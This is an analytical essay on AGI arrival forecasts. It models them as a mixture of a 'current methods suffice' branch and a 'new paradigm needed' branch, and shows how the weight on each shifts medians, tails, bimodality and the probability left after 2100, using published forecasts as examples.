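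The fast variant also supports Scott Alexander's view that the need for a new paradigm wouldn't put AGI far off. If he is right about how long it would take to find one, someone could be certain that current methods will fail and still have a median of January 2039. His opponents would do better to dispute his estimate of that search time than to argue for a higher q.

### Forecasters whose medians moved

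Real forecasts show the same effect, although forecasters seldom say how much of a change was due to q. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast the scenario *AI 2027* was meant to represent. In 2018 he put 30% on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, from which AI Futures Project estimates a median of around 2070. By early 2020 he had raised that probability to 40%, and the estimated median moves to around 2050. An increase of ten points thus made the median twenty years earlier. Both medians are rough because they were estimated later, each from a single stated probability, but the size of the change makes sense. Going from 30% in 2040 to 50% in 2070 means gaining two-thirds of a point a year, and at that rate ten points take 15 years.

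Kokotajlo's recent forecasts are much less sensitive to this weight. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that Kokotajlo gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The essay uses "transformative" for AI that could, for example, take over the world if misaligned or double the rate of technological progress. His median falls in the next term, when the cumulative probability rises by almost nine points a year, so lowering it by ten points would delay the median by little more than a year. If it fell by much more than that, the median would pass into the following term, when the probability rises about a third as fast.

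Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, had a more lopsided forecast in 2021. He gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If we draw straight lines between those figures, his probability rose by 1.7 percentage points a year before the median and 0.4 after it. Adding ten percentage points to his curve would have moved his median about 6 years earlier, while subtracting ten would have moved it about 24 years later. In July 2022, after AI did better than he expected on two benchmarks, he raised his probability for 2036 to about 20% and moved his median to around 2050.

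Alexander's forecast is steeper near the middle. In *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Losing ten points of probability would make his median about four years later. He allows that existing AI may be fundamentally unsuitable, and much of his probability after 2045 comes from a suspicion that he may be wrong about everything. These doubts are too small to put his median on the flat part of the curve.

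Lifland has also described an adjustment that resembles a small q. In April 2025, two versions of a timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. His own median was 2030, partly because he gave some weight to the model being mistaken or incomplete. That is two or three years later, about as far as a modest weight on a slower branch moves a short median. But allowing for errors in a model doesn't always lengthen a forecast. By January 2026, his median for AI that matches top human experts was 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because he thought the model's rate of progress after automated coding was too slow.

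Abram Demski's swings between single-digit years and decades, which he described to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, look less extreme in this light. On the running example's curves, a median of 9 years needs a q of 35% and a median of 20 years needs 59%. Each conversation would have to move him by about 24 points, which is a lot, but he wouldn't have to switch from confidence in current methods to confidence that they will fail. With the slow variant's curve, 17 points would be enough. (His forecast was for superintelligence, and his colleagues may have changed his view of the branches as well as their weights.)

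Rearranging the first equation gives the weight implied by any median m: q = [F_S(m) − 1/2] / [F_S(m) − F_N(m)]. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in August 2026, gives Ord's median for transformative AI as 2038. The newsletter version of Ord's Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, cites Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. If both men used the running example's curves, and each median fell in the middle of its year, Ord's q would be 45% and Erdil's 57%. Neither uses those curves, and they are forecasting different events, but the calculation shows that a seven-year gap between medians can correspond to a difference of only 12 percentage points in q.

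Inferring q from a median works badly when the median is short. Values of q from zero to 30% all give medians between 6 and 8.3 years, so a forecaster who expects AGI around 2034 has revealed very little about her q. Very late medians are ambiguous for a different reason, which is that a slower insight branch can produce the same date with a lower q. The forum post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* gives a median of "2075ish" and warns that the number is close to a guess. Counting from 2027, that date fits both the running example with q at 100% and the slow variant with q at about 63%.

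That post suggests modelling arrival as a mixture of several distributions, then stretching them according to how many people do original AI research. The formula for dm/dq still works with more than two branches. Moving weight from one branch to another shifts the median at a rate equal to the gap between their curves divided by the density of the whole mixture.

### The mean and the chance by a fixed date

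If both branches have a finite average waiting time, the mean of the combined forecast changes linearly with q, and each percentage point of q adds 1% of the difference between the two averages. The running example has no finite mean once q is above zero, because the insight branch has a 15% chance of no arrival. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a forum post from April 2026, suggests one alternative, the conditional mean, which averages only over the futures in which AGI arrives. Its writer suspects that most people who quote a timeline mean the median.

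In the running example, raising q from zero to 10% increases the conditional mean by 4.1 years, from 7.2 to 11.3, but increases the median by only half a year. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 4.8 years to the conditional mean and 7 to the median. The conditional mean is only roughly linear in q because it excludes futures without AGI, which make up 15% of the insight branch.

The chance of arrival by a fixed date is linear in q, the probability that AI needs a new paradigm, so each ten-point rise in q lowers that chance by the same amount. Raising q from 50% to 60% cuts the chance of arrival by January 2037 from 41.9% to 34.2%, and moves the median from around the start of 2041 to January 2048. This slight increase in doubt about current methods therefore delays the median by about seven years.

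Because the chance of arrival by any date is linear in q, a forecaster who is unsure of q can use the average of her estimates. If she thinks 30% and 70% are equally good estimates, she can set q to 50%, which gives a median of 14 years. Averaging the two medians, 8.3 and 28.7 years, would wrongly give 18.5. AI Futures Project similarly warns that setting every input in its own model to its median value sometimes gives a date well away from the median of many simulations.

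### The link to robust statistics

Statisticians developed a general version of this sensitivity analysis to see how much a few bad observations can distort an estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence curve, also called the influence function, as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". For each value y, it gives the change in the estimate when a tiny share of the distribution is replaced with probability concentrated at y, divided by the size of that share.

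The influence of y on the mean is y minus the mean, which has no upper limit. Its influence on the median is 0.5/f(m) if y is later than the median and −0.5/f(m) if it is earlier, however far away y is. The average influence on the median is [0.5 − F_N(m)]/f(m) over the insight branch and [0.5 − F_S(m)]/f(m) over the sufficiency branch. Raising q moves probability from the sufficiency branch to the insight branch, so dm/dq is the first average minus the second.

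The forecaster who trusts current methods completely has a median of 6 years and a mean of 7.2. If she moves 1% of her probability to arrival in 1,000 years, her mean rises to 17.1 years. Her median moves by less than three weeks, and it would move by the same amount if she gave that 1% to arrival in 100 years or to no arrival at all.

*Robust estimators*, a section of an online statistics text, uses a contamination model with the same form as the two-branch forecast. Most of the data come from a main distribution, and a share below one half comes from another distribution, which could be anything. That limit is also where the median fails, because a majority of bad data can move it any distance. For the same reason, the forecaster's median has no upper limit once q reaches 50%.

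Raising q from zero to 20% makes the median only 14 months later, but it moves the 90th percentile by decades. A statistician wants an estimate that ignores contamination because the bad observations are mistakes. The insight branch isn't a mistake, so a forecaster who takes it seriously has reason to want a summary that responds to it.

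## When two branches give two peaks, and when they do not

When a forecaster splits her probability between two branches, the combined density curve often has only one peak, even though each branch has its own. If the first branch's density falls faster than the second's rises, their sum keeps falling, and nobody could tell from the graph that she had combined two branches.

### How far apart the branches must be

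Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, used a US health survey of people in their twenties to show that an equal mix of men's and women's heights has a single peak. Statistics textbooks often use these combined heights as an example of a bimodal, or two-peaked, distribution. Men in the survey averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The averages are 5.2 inches apart, and a second peak would need a gap of about 6.1.

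The rule for the simplest case dates from 1904. Two normal curves with equal weights and the same standard deviation add up to a curve with two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This follows from the shape of the bell curve, which bends downwards like a dome within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards like a bowl beyond that. If the means are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend downwards at the halfway point, and the sum has its single peak there. If they are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the halfway point, and the sum has a dip. The dip is shallow at first. Schilling and colleagues calculate that it is 36% deep when the means are about three standard deviations apart.

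When the spreads are equal, unequal weights increase the gap needed for two peaks. The gap must exceed 2.44 standard deviations for a 60/40 mix and 2.72 for a 70/30 mix. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) gives a quick rule for smaller weights. If the smaller weight is p and the gap is d standard deviations, there are two peaks whenever p × exp(d²/8) is at least 1. A branch with a 10% weight therefore gets its own peak if it is 4.3 standard deviations away, and a branch with a 1% weight gets one at 6.1. The rule is stricter than necessary, since at a gap of three standard deviations it requires a weight of 32%, when about 20% is enough.

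For curves that also differ in spread, Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, give an exact test, with a simpler proof of a result from 1969. Let d be the gap between the means divided by the first curve's standard deviation, and r the second curve's variance divided by the first's. The test looks for values of α between 0 and 1 that satisfy

(r(1 − α) + α)³ = α(1 − α) × r × d²

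If two such values of α do not exist, the sum has one peak whatever the weights. If they do, each gives a boundary for the first curve's weight, 1/(1 + [α/(1 − α)] × [φ₁/φ₂]). Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the heights of the two curves at a distance of αd/(r(1 − α) + α) from the first mean, measured in units of the first standard deviation. The sum has two peaks only when the first curve's weight lies between the two boundaries.

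### One forecast on two time axes

Both branches of the running example are lognormal, so these rules apply to the logarithm of the waiting time. On that scale the branches are normal curves with means 1.90 apart and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, so d is 3.16 and r is 1.78. The equation then has solutions at 0.296 and 0.929, which means the forecast has two peaks on a logarithmic axis when the sufficiency branch accounts for between 25% and 73% of the futures in which AGI arrives. Because AGI never arrives in 15% of the insight branch, this range corresponds to q between 31% and 78%.

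With q at 50%, those peaks come after 6.3 and 38.3 years, with a shallow dip between them at 19.4 years. In calendar years, the same forecast has one peak, after 4.2 years. The illustrative figures below show both versions.

| Years from January 2027 | Chance of arrival per year | Chance of arrival within 10% of that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 6.3 | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
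| 19.4 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 38.3 | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 80 | 0.2% | 2.9% |

The chance per year keeps falling after the first row, but the last column rises again at 38.3 years. This is because a window of plus or minus 10% covers 3.9 years around the 19.4-year mark and 7.7 years around the 38.3-year mark. The longer window more than offsets the lower chance per year.

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios of time, so the curve's height on that axis is t × f(t), the waiting time multiplied by the ordinary density. This product rises wherever the density falls more slowly than 1/t. It rises between 19.4 and 38.3 years because the wait almost doubles while the density drops by only 43%. On a calendar axis the same stretch is a shoulder, where the density keeps falling but more slowly than before. It falls by two-thirds between years 10 and 20, then by less than half between years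 20 and 40.

Percentiles are the same whether the axis shows years or their logarithm. The wait for AGI is under 14 years exactly when its logarithm is below the logarithm of 14, so the median is 14 years on either scale. People need to state the axis when they call a forecast bimodal, but not when they quote its median.

A second peak appears in calendar years only if the insight branch's density rises faster than the sufficiency branch's density falls. With equal weights, the rise offsets at most 15% of the fall, and after 21 years the insight branch's density is falling too. The running example has two calendar peaks only if q is between about 87% and 93%, and even at 90% the dip between them is 4% deep.

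A narrower insight branch would produce a second peak much more easily. Halving its log standard deviation to 0.4, with q back at 50%, gives a clear second peak after about 34 years, with a probability of 1.2% a year, compared with 0.7% in the dip between the peaks. But a forecaster who chooses so narrow a branch is claiming to know a lot about the timing of a discovery nobody has made. If AGI arrives at all in that branch, she gives an 80% chance that the wait is between 24 and 67 years, compared with 14 to 111 years in the running example.

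### Whether a breakthrough adds a bump

Forum discussions have raised the same question by asking whether AGI timelines are "bumpy". One answer was that they are, because either ordinary progress in deep learning leads to AGI or there is a roadblock that only a major breakthrough can clear. On this view, the first possibility adds a bump within the next two decades, and simulating a whole brain might add another. The breakthrough adds none, because it could happen at any time and could have happened already.

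That is right about the discovery itself if it is equally likely in every year until someone makes it. The wait is then exponential, with a density that is highest on the first day and then falls. But AGI would come later than the discovery, so the insight branch does have a bump. In the fast-insight variant, its density is zero for three years, jumps to 11% a year and then declines. The jump comes shortly before the sufficiency branch's peak at 4.2 years. With q at 50%, the combined curve has a single peak at 3.4 years, when the insight branch's density starts to fall faster than the sufficiency branch's rises.

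Another forum exchange concerned the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given period, such as the next year, if it hasn't arrived already. One participant described his forecast as roughly bimodal. If AGI didn't come before 2030, he would conclude that several more steps were needed. Someone replied that the hazard rate could be high now and lower later, but saw no reason for a sharp drop. New resources can take longer than expected to reach the right projects, and new ideas can take longer to produce results, which spreads the chance of success over many years. A sudden drop would make sense only for someone who had a specific method in mind and thought that, if it failed, nothing similar would work.

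This is a good objection to a sharp gap between two peaks, but not to having two branches. In the running example, with q at 50%, the hazard rate falls from 8% a year after five years to 4.8% after ten and 2.2% after twenty, and it never rises again. So the forecaster can be quite unsure whether current methods are enough without expecting AGI to be likely in the early 2030s, unlikely in the 2040s and likely again in the 2060s.

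### What published curves could contain

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that everyone's forecast should have roughly the same shape, with one early peak and a long right tail. His examples include three 2023 forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians are far apart, but the curves overlap a good deal and have the same shape stretched to different lengths. Ord thinks a forecaster "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of the three.

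Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. With q at 45%, the value that matched his 2038 median, the running example comes close to both ends, reaching 10% after 3.5 years and 90% after 120. In calendar years it has one early peak. So a curve like Ord's could contain an insight branch with almost half the probability and show no second peak.

The match doesn't mean Ord built his forecast this way. Ray and Lindsay point out that a population with one peak may consist of two normal groups, or of one group whose distribution isn't normal. A curve drawn by hand to express broad uncertainty could pass through the same three points. Ord does think AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs, but he is also unsure how long computing power can keep growing, and that uncertainty would lengthen the tail too.

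Ord reports Kokotajlo's current forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030. A single lognormal curve with a median of four years from early 2026 and a log standard deviation of 0.6 also peaks in late 2028, with 27% of its probability before the peak, so these figures alone aren't evidence of two branches.

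But Kokotajlo's tail is too heavy for that curve. The lognormal would put about 5% on arrival after January 2037, and he puts 24%. The extra 19 points could come from an insight branch. If that branch were as slow as the running example's, his q could be at most 25%, because nearly all of the branch's probability falls after that date. With the fast-insight curve, q could be as high as 43%. The tail might equally reflect that he doubts his model, or that he expects progress to slow down for reasons unrelated to missing ideas.

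### A slowdown with no missing insight

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, gave one such reason in 2025. He argued that AI improves quickly because computing power and the research workforce are both growing quickly, and that neither can keep up its pace much beyond 2030. He estimated that the computing power available for AI was tripling every year. The largest companies could afford a $10 billion training run by 2028, but the next tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions and the one after that trillions. AI chips would be using at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but producing fifty times as many would be very hard.

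Research has a similar limit, because each discovery makes the next one harder and a steady rate of progress therefore needs a growing number of researchers. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the supply of talent can't support such growth for long. Todd concludes that either AI becomes capable of transforming the world by around 2030, perhaps by taking over enough research to sustain progress, or progress slows sharply. He considers the two outcomes roughly equally likely, though his estimate varies between 30% and 80% from day to day.

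As an example of the slowdown, he says that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half if computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling. The 14-year figure seems to be right only if the two combined grew by 50%. If each grew by 50%, the advance would take about seven years, which is still much longer than two and a half.

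This produces a two-part forecast even when q is zero. Suppose current methods are certain to be enough, and progress follows the sufficiency curve until January 2031, then runs at one-fifth speed. Arrivals that would have come in year 6 now come in year 14, because the last two years' worth of progress takes ten. The median is therefore 14 years, the same as in the two-branch forecast with q at 50%. These figures are also illustrative.

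| Years from January 2027 | Two branches, q at 50% | Slowdown in 2031, q at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.2% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 41.9% | 40.6% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| 40 | 71.2% | 85.1% |
| 73 | 82.9% | 96.5% |

The forecasts look the same if you compare only their medians and ten-year figures. They differ most in the second half of the century, which is too late to help anyone decide between the two explanations in the 2030s.

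Measuring progress against computing power instead of the date would help sooner. If resources are the only limit, each tenfold increase in computing power should still improve AI about as much as before, but these increases should come less often. If current methods are running out, each increase should yield less improvement even while spending keeps growing. The pattern of failures would also help. A shortage of computing power should delay progress on most tasks, whereas a missing idea could stall it on one kind of work. The second pattern fits Todd's own best case against rapid progress, which is that training by trial and error works on problems with checkable answers, but AI might stay poor at long, ill-defined tasks that have none.

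New power stations and chip factories should restart progress if a shortage of resources had stalled it, but they would do much less if the method had reached its limit. A recovery after they were built would therefore be further evidence that resources were the problem.

Each cause can also lead to the other. Todd expects slower growth in computing power to reduce the chance of discovering a new paradigm, so a shortage of resources would also lengthen the insight branch. Conversely, models that stay poor at long, ill-defined tasks might not earn enough to justify larger training runs, and investors would then cut spending. Under either forecast, progress and spending would both be slow. The best clue to the original cause would be which slowed first, and finding out would require records of how much each training run improved the models before the cuts.

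## Arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all

With q at 50%, the running example gives AGI an 83% chance of arriving by January 2100. The other 17%, the *post-2100 mass*, covers futures in which AGI arrives later and futures in which nobody ever builds it. When forecasters publish only a figure for 2100, readers can't tell how the remainder is split between the two.

### Splitting the remainder by branch

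The probability that AGI hasn't arrived by a date T is 1 − F(T), and the insight branch's share of it is

share = q × [1 − F_N(T)] / [1 − F(T)]

In the running example, the insight branch has a 34.2% chance of producing no AGI by January 2100. Of this, 15 points are the chance that AGI never arrives and 19.2 the chance that it arrives later. The sufficiency branch has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of producing no AGI by then, so the overall chance is almost exactly 0.342 × q. With q at 50%, it is 17.1%, with 7.5 points for never and 9.6 for late arrival.

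That result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing interferes with a method that works. A war could destroy the chip factories, governments could agree on a lasting ban, or a catastrophe could end industrial civilisation before anyone built AGI. Suppose these risks give the sufficiency branch a 5% chance of never producing AGI and leave the insight branch unchanged. The figures are illustrative.

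| q | No AGI by 2100, original example | No AGI by 2100, with the 5% | Insight branch's share, with the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 26% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 7.9% | 43% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 63% |
| 50% | 17.1% | 19.6% | 87% |

With q at 20%, the sufficiency branch contributes 4 points to the probability of no arrival by 2100, because its 5% applies to four-fifths of all futures, and the insight branch contributes 6.8. When q is below about 13%, most of that probability comes from futures in which current methods would have worked. Anyone inferring q from a forecaster's figure for 2100 therefore has to ask about war and regulation too. Dividing the 10.8% total by 0.342, the insight branch's own probability of no arrival by 2100, gives a q of 32% instead of the forecaster's 20%.

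### An insight nobody finds, and an AGI that somebody prevents

AGI might never arrive because researchers are free to build it but never learn how, or because something such as an international ban stops them from building it or from finding out how. More research funding would help only in the first case. A higher chance of a ban is no reason to raise q, the probability that AGI needs a new paradigm, because a ban doesn't change whether current methods are enough.

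The two causes don't correspond exactly to the two branches, because war or regulation can also interrupt the search for a new paradigm. The longer the search takes, the more likely an interruption becomes. If the chance of a permanent stop is the same every year, a rate of about 0.7% would produce the 5% chance of no arrival in the sufficiency branch, where the average wait is seven years. In the insight branch, the same rate would cut the chance of AGI by 2100 from 66% to 52%.

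With q at 20%, the post-2100 mass is then 13.6%. The insight branch accounts for 71% of that, but prevention accounts for half of it: 4 points from the sufficiency branch and 2.8 from insight-branch futures that would otherwise have had AGI by 2100. (A temporary pause is different. It moves arrival later, and adds to the post-2100 mass only if it pushes AGI past the end of the century.)

Published forecasts differ in whether they account for events that would prevent AI from arriving. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) based its probability that AI never arrives on catastrophe. By contrast, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised AI Futures Project's forecasts in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they decided that their dates would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. According to the update, their earlier supplementary materials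 had implied an allowance for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them had explicitly assumed no slowdown.

If a forecast assumes that nothing stops development, a reader who wants an unconditional figure has to account for the chance that something does. If the forecast gives 80% by some date, and the reader sees a 10% chance that a ban or a war will have stopped development by then, the result is 0.9 × 80%, or 72%. This calculation assumes that prevention is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. Fast progress might well alarm governments more, in which case a ban would remove more of the early arrivals.

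### Why the late percentiles move first

As q increases, the late percentiles shift well before the median changes much. These illustrative figures are for the original running example, without the 5%.

| q | Median wait (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Post-2100 mass | Never-arrives mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 12.9 | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 20.7 | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 7.2 | 48 | 6.8% | 3.0% |
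| 30% | 8.3 | 75 | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 10.1 | 103 | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 14.0 | 140 | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 21.0 | 208 | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| 70% | 28.7 | none | 23.9% | 10.5% |

Raising q from zero to 20% delays the median by 1.2 years and the 90th percentile by 35 years. The formula for the median's sensitivity to q also works at other percentiles. With q at zero, the gap between the branch curves at the 90th percentile is 83 percentage points, and the density is only 2.3 points a year. The first percentage point of q therefore delays the 90th percentile by more than four months, compared with 16 days for the median.

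After that the 90th percentile rises faster, because the sufficiency branch can bring the cumulative probability to 90% on its own only if q is below 10%. For the median, the same limit is 50%. Once q is above 10%, some of the 90% has to come from the slow branch, so raising q from 10% to 20% adds 27 years to the 90th percentile. A forecaster with modest doubts about current methods can therefore have almost the same median as someone with none, but a 90th percentile decades later.

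Prevention also affects the late tail much more than the median. With q at 20%, the 5% chance that something stops the sufficiency branch raises the median from 7.2 to 7.6 years and the 90th percentile from 48 to 84. A long tail is good evidence that a forecaster takes some slow or failed scenario seriously, but it doesn't show which one.

### Percentiles and averages that do not exist

The running example's combined curve levels off at 1 − 0.15q, the chance that AGI ever arrives. Percentiles above that level have no date. The 90th percentile no longer has a date when q reaches two-thirds, the 95th at one-third, and the 99th at 6.7%. With the 5% included, the curve levels off lower, and the 90th percentile no longer has a date when q reaches 50%.

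Just below these limits, the percentile still exists, but its date means very little. With q at 65%, the 90th percentile comes after 323 years, in 2350. Nobody has grounds for such a precise forecast so far ahead, and a slightly larger chance of no arrival would remove the date. The post-2100 mass is a better summary because it can be calculated for every forecast and rises by the same 3.4 points for each ten-point increase in q.

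Tables of forecasts often don't distinguish arrival after 2100 from no arrival. Epoch AI's review of older models lists ">2100" as the 90th percentile of Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors forecast, and as both the median and the 90th percentile of Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors. In the running example, a q of 30% gives 2102 and a q of 70% gives no date, but a table in this style would show ">2100" for both.

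The average waiting time fails much sooner. If "never" has no number attached to it, the average is undefined, because part of the distribution has nothing to contribute to the sum. If "never" counts as an infinite wait, the average is infinite, however small the probability. In the running example, the curve 1 − F(t) never falls below 0.15q, so the area under it has no limit. With q at 20%, the area over the first 1,000 years is at least 30 years, and over the first million it is at least 30,000. (A long enough tail can do this without any chance of never, as Lindy's law does.)

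People who run simulations can miss this problem. A program has to stop each run at some date. If the modeller records that date as the arrival date for runs that haven't reached AGI, the mean will be finite, but it will depend partly on the stopping date she chose. If 3% of runs never reach AGI, moving the stopping date from 2200 to 3200 adds at least 30 years to the mean.

One sound version of this calculation uses a stated, fixed stopping date. Statisticians who study survival times call the result a restricted mean. Up to January 2100, the average number of years without AGI is 7.2 in the sufficiency branch and 47.5 in the insight branch. The combined average rises linearly with q, from 15 years when q is 20% to 27 when q is 50%. It would suit someone planning for the years before AGI arrives, but it isn't a forecast of the arrival date.

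### Tails that forecasters adjusted by hand

In December 2025, AI Futures Project published a new model of when AI would reach several milestones. One was the automated coder, an AI able to replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. It would probably come before AGI. With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062 for the automated coder. Lifland's own forecast put the median about a year and a half later, in mid 2032, and the 90th percentile 23 years later, in 2085.

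A small weight on a slow branch would have had the same effect. If the model's output was roughly lognormal and the running example's slow curve starts at the beginning of 2026, giving that curve a weight of 13% moves the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to about 2085, very close to Lifland's adjustments. This match doesn't establish that his q is 13%.

His stated reasons don't support that. He mainly thought that the model probably contained unknown mistakes and limitations, and that events had proved him right to allow for this in the previous model. He also worried about a shortage of training data, which the model didn't treat separately, if AI-generated data couldn't fill the gap. A lasting shortage might count as a failure of current methods, but a mistake in the model could be of any kind. AI Futures Project also warned that reality is more likely to depart from the model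 the further the model is extrapolated, and that it would never confidently extend the trend for thirty years. That is a reason to widen the tail even without a particular obstacle in mind.

The model's tail was long even before Lifland adjusted it. He described one cause to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Like Benjamin Todd, he expects growth in investment, computing power and research staff to slow within a few years if AGI doesn't come soon. The model therefore measures progress against these inputs instead of calendar time. It also allows for trends of different shapes, but those make less difference to the tail. When Daniel Kokotajlo replaced an accelerating trend with a steady exponential one in his version, the automated coder was delayed by only five years, to 2034.

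Kokotajlo kept the model's median for his own forecast but widened the distribution on both sides, with a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. His reasons included uncertainty about the trend in how long a coding task AI can complete, which the model took from tests by the organisation METR. He didn't know whether the trend would speed up or what task length would be enough, and thought it might be a month or a hundred years. He also thought the recent acceleration might fade, because companies had rapidly expanded training by trial and error and couldn't keep doing so at the same pace. He decided to lean towards caution.

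Kokotajlo gives less weight to missing ideas. Most claims about the limits of current methods don't impress him, because deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another. He takes two limits seriously: today's systems don't keep learning as they work, and they need far more data than people do. But he thinks AI could match humans in both respects within a few years, and might automate nearly all AI research even before it does. He expects new paradigms to follow soon after that automation.

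If he is right about the order of events, AGI arrives only slightly later in the insight branch than in the sufficiency branch, so q has little effect on the tail. If he is wrong and the insight branch is as slow as in the running example, his 6% caps q at about 8%, because that branch has more than a three-quarters chance of producing no AGI by 2050. With the fast-insight curve, the cap is about 20%. Both caps are much lower than the 25% and 43% allowed by his later figure for arrival after January 2037. A late date usually constrains q better because delays unrelated to missing ideas have had longer to resolve by then.

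Neither man said how much of his tail was for no arrival at all. AI Futures Project wrote in January 2026 that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built", so most of each tail is presumably for late arrival. Scott Alexander's tail is also mostly about things other than paradigms. In *My AI Opinions*, he says he gives 25% to dates after 2045 partly to leave room for intelligent people who see AI as a normal technology, and partly because of a general suspicion that dramatic things don't happen, which he admits he overapplies.

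### How these forecasts changed in 2026

The August 2026 update moved most dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because three methods gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. One extrapolated the length of tasks AI can do, the second the speed-up it gives programmers, and the third the revenue of AI companies. Lifland still added time for unknown mistakes and for data.

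Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. The model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which raised the chance of a later date by a third for 2030 and roughly doubled it for 2035. He cited unknown problems, and suggested that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might also improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold back its use. This is another source of delay that q may not capture, depending on whether the solution is a refinement or a discovery.

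In November 2026 the dates moved much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. After seeing this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

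The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the dates will be later if laboratories or governments pace or pause frontier AI. A forecaster could accept all of the technical evidence and still raise her post-2100 probability, if she thought the same evidence would persuade governments to impose a lasting ban. The earlier dates also don't require a lower q, because automated researchers could look for a missing paradigm too, which would bring F_N forward along with F_S.

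### Medians that assume AGI arrives

Some surveys ask separately whether AGI will arrive and when. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put both questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

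The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The year 2050 is the experts' conditional median, not the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not. A single forecaster with all of the experts' figures would multiply the conditional 50% by 80%, giving AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Her unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so her unconditional median is around 2057. Her 90th percentile is after 2100, if it exists at all.

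The correction grows quickly as the chance of arrival falls. For someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, the overall median is the 83rd percentile of her conditional curve, and someone who gives it less than 50% has no median before 2100.

A panel's medians don't combine this neatly, because the panelist who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. Here is an invented panel of three.

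| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Ben | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Carla | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the panel's two medians gives 40%, but the median panelist gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050. The product can also be too high. If the three pairs of answers were 80% and 20%, 60% and 50%, and 95% and 90%, the medians would again be 80% and 50%, but the median chance by 2050 would be 30%. The product is exact when ranking the panelists by either answer gives the same order. That may be roughly true of AI experts, since people who doubt that AGI will come at all tend to expect it late if it does. Checking this would require their individual answers, so the 2057 figure is best treated as an approximation.

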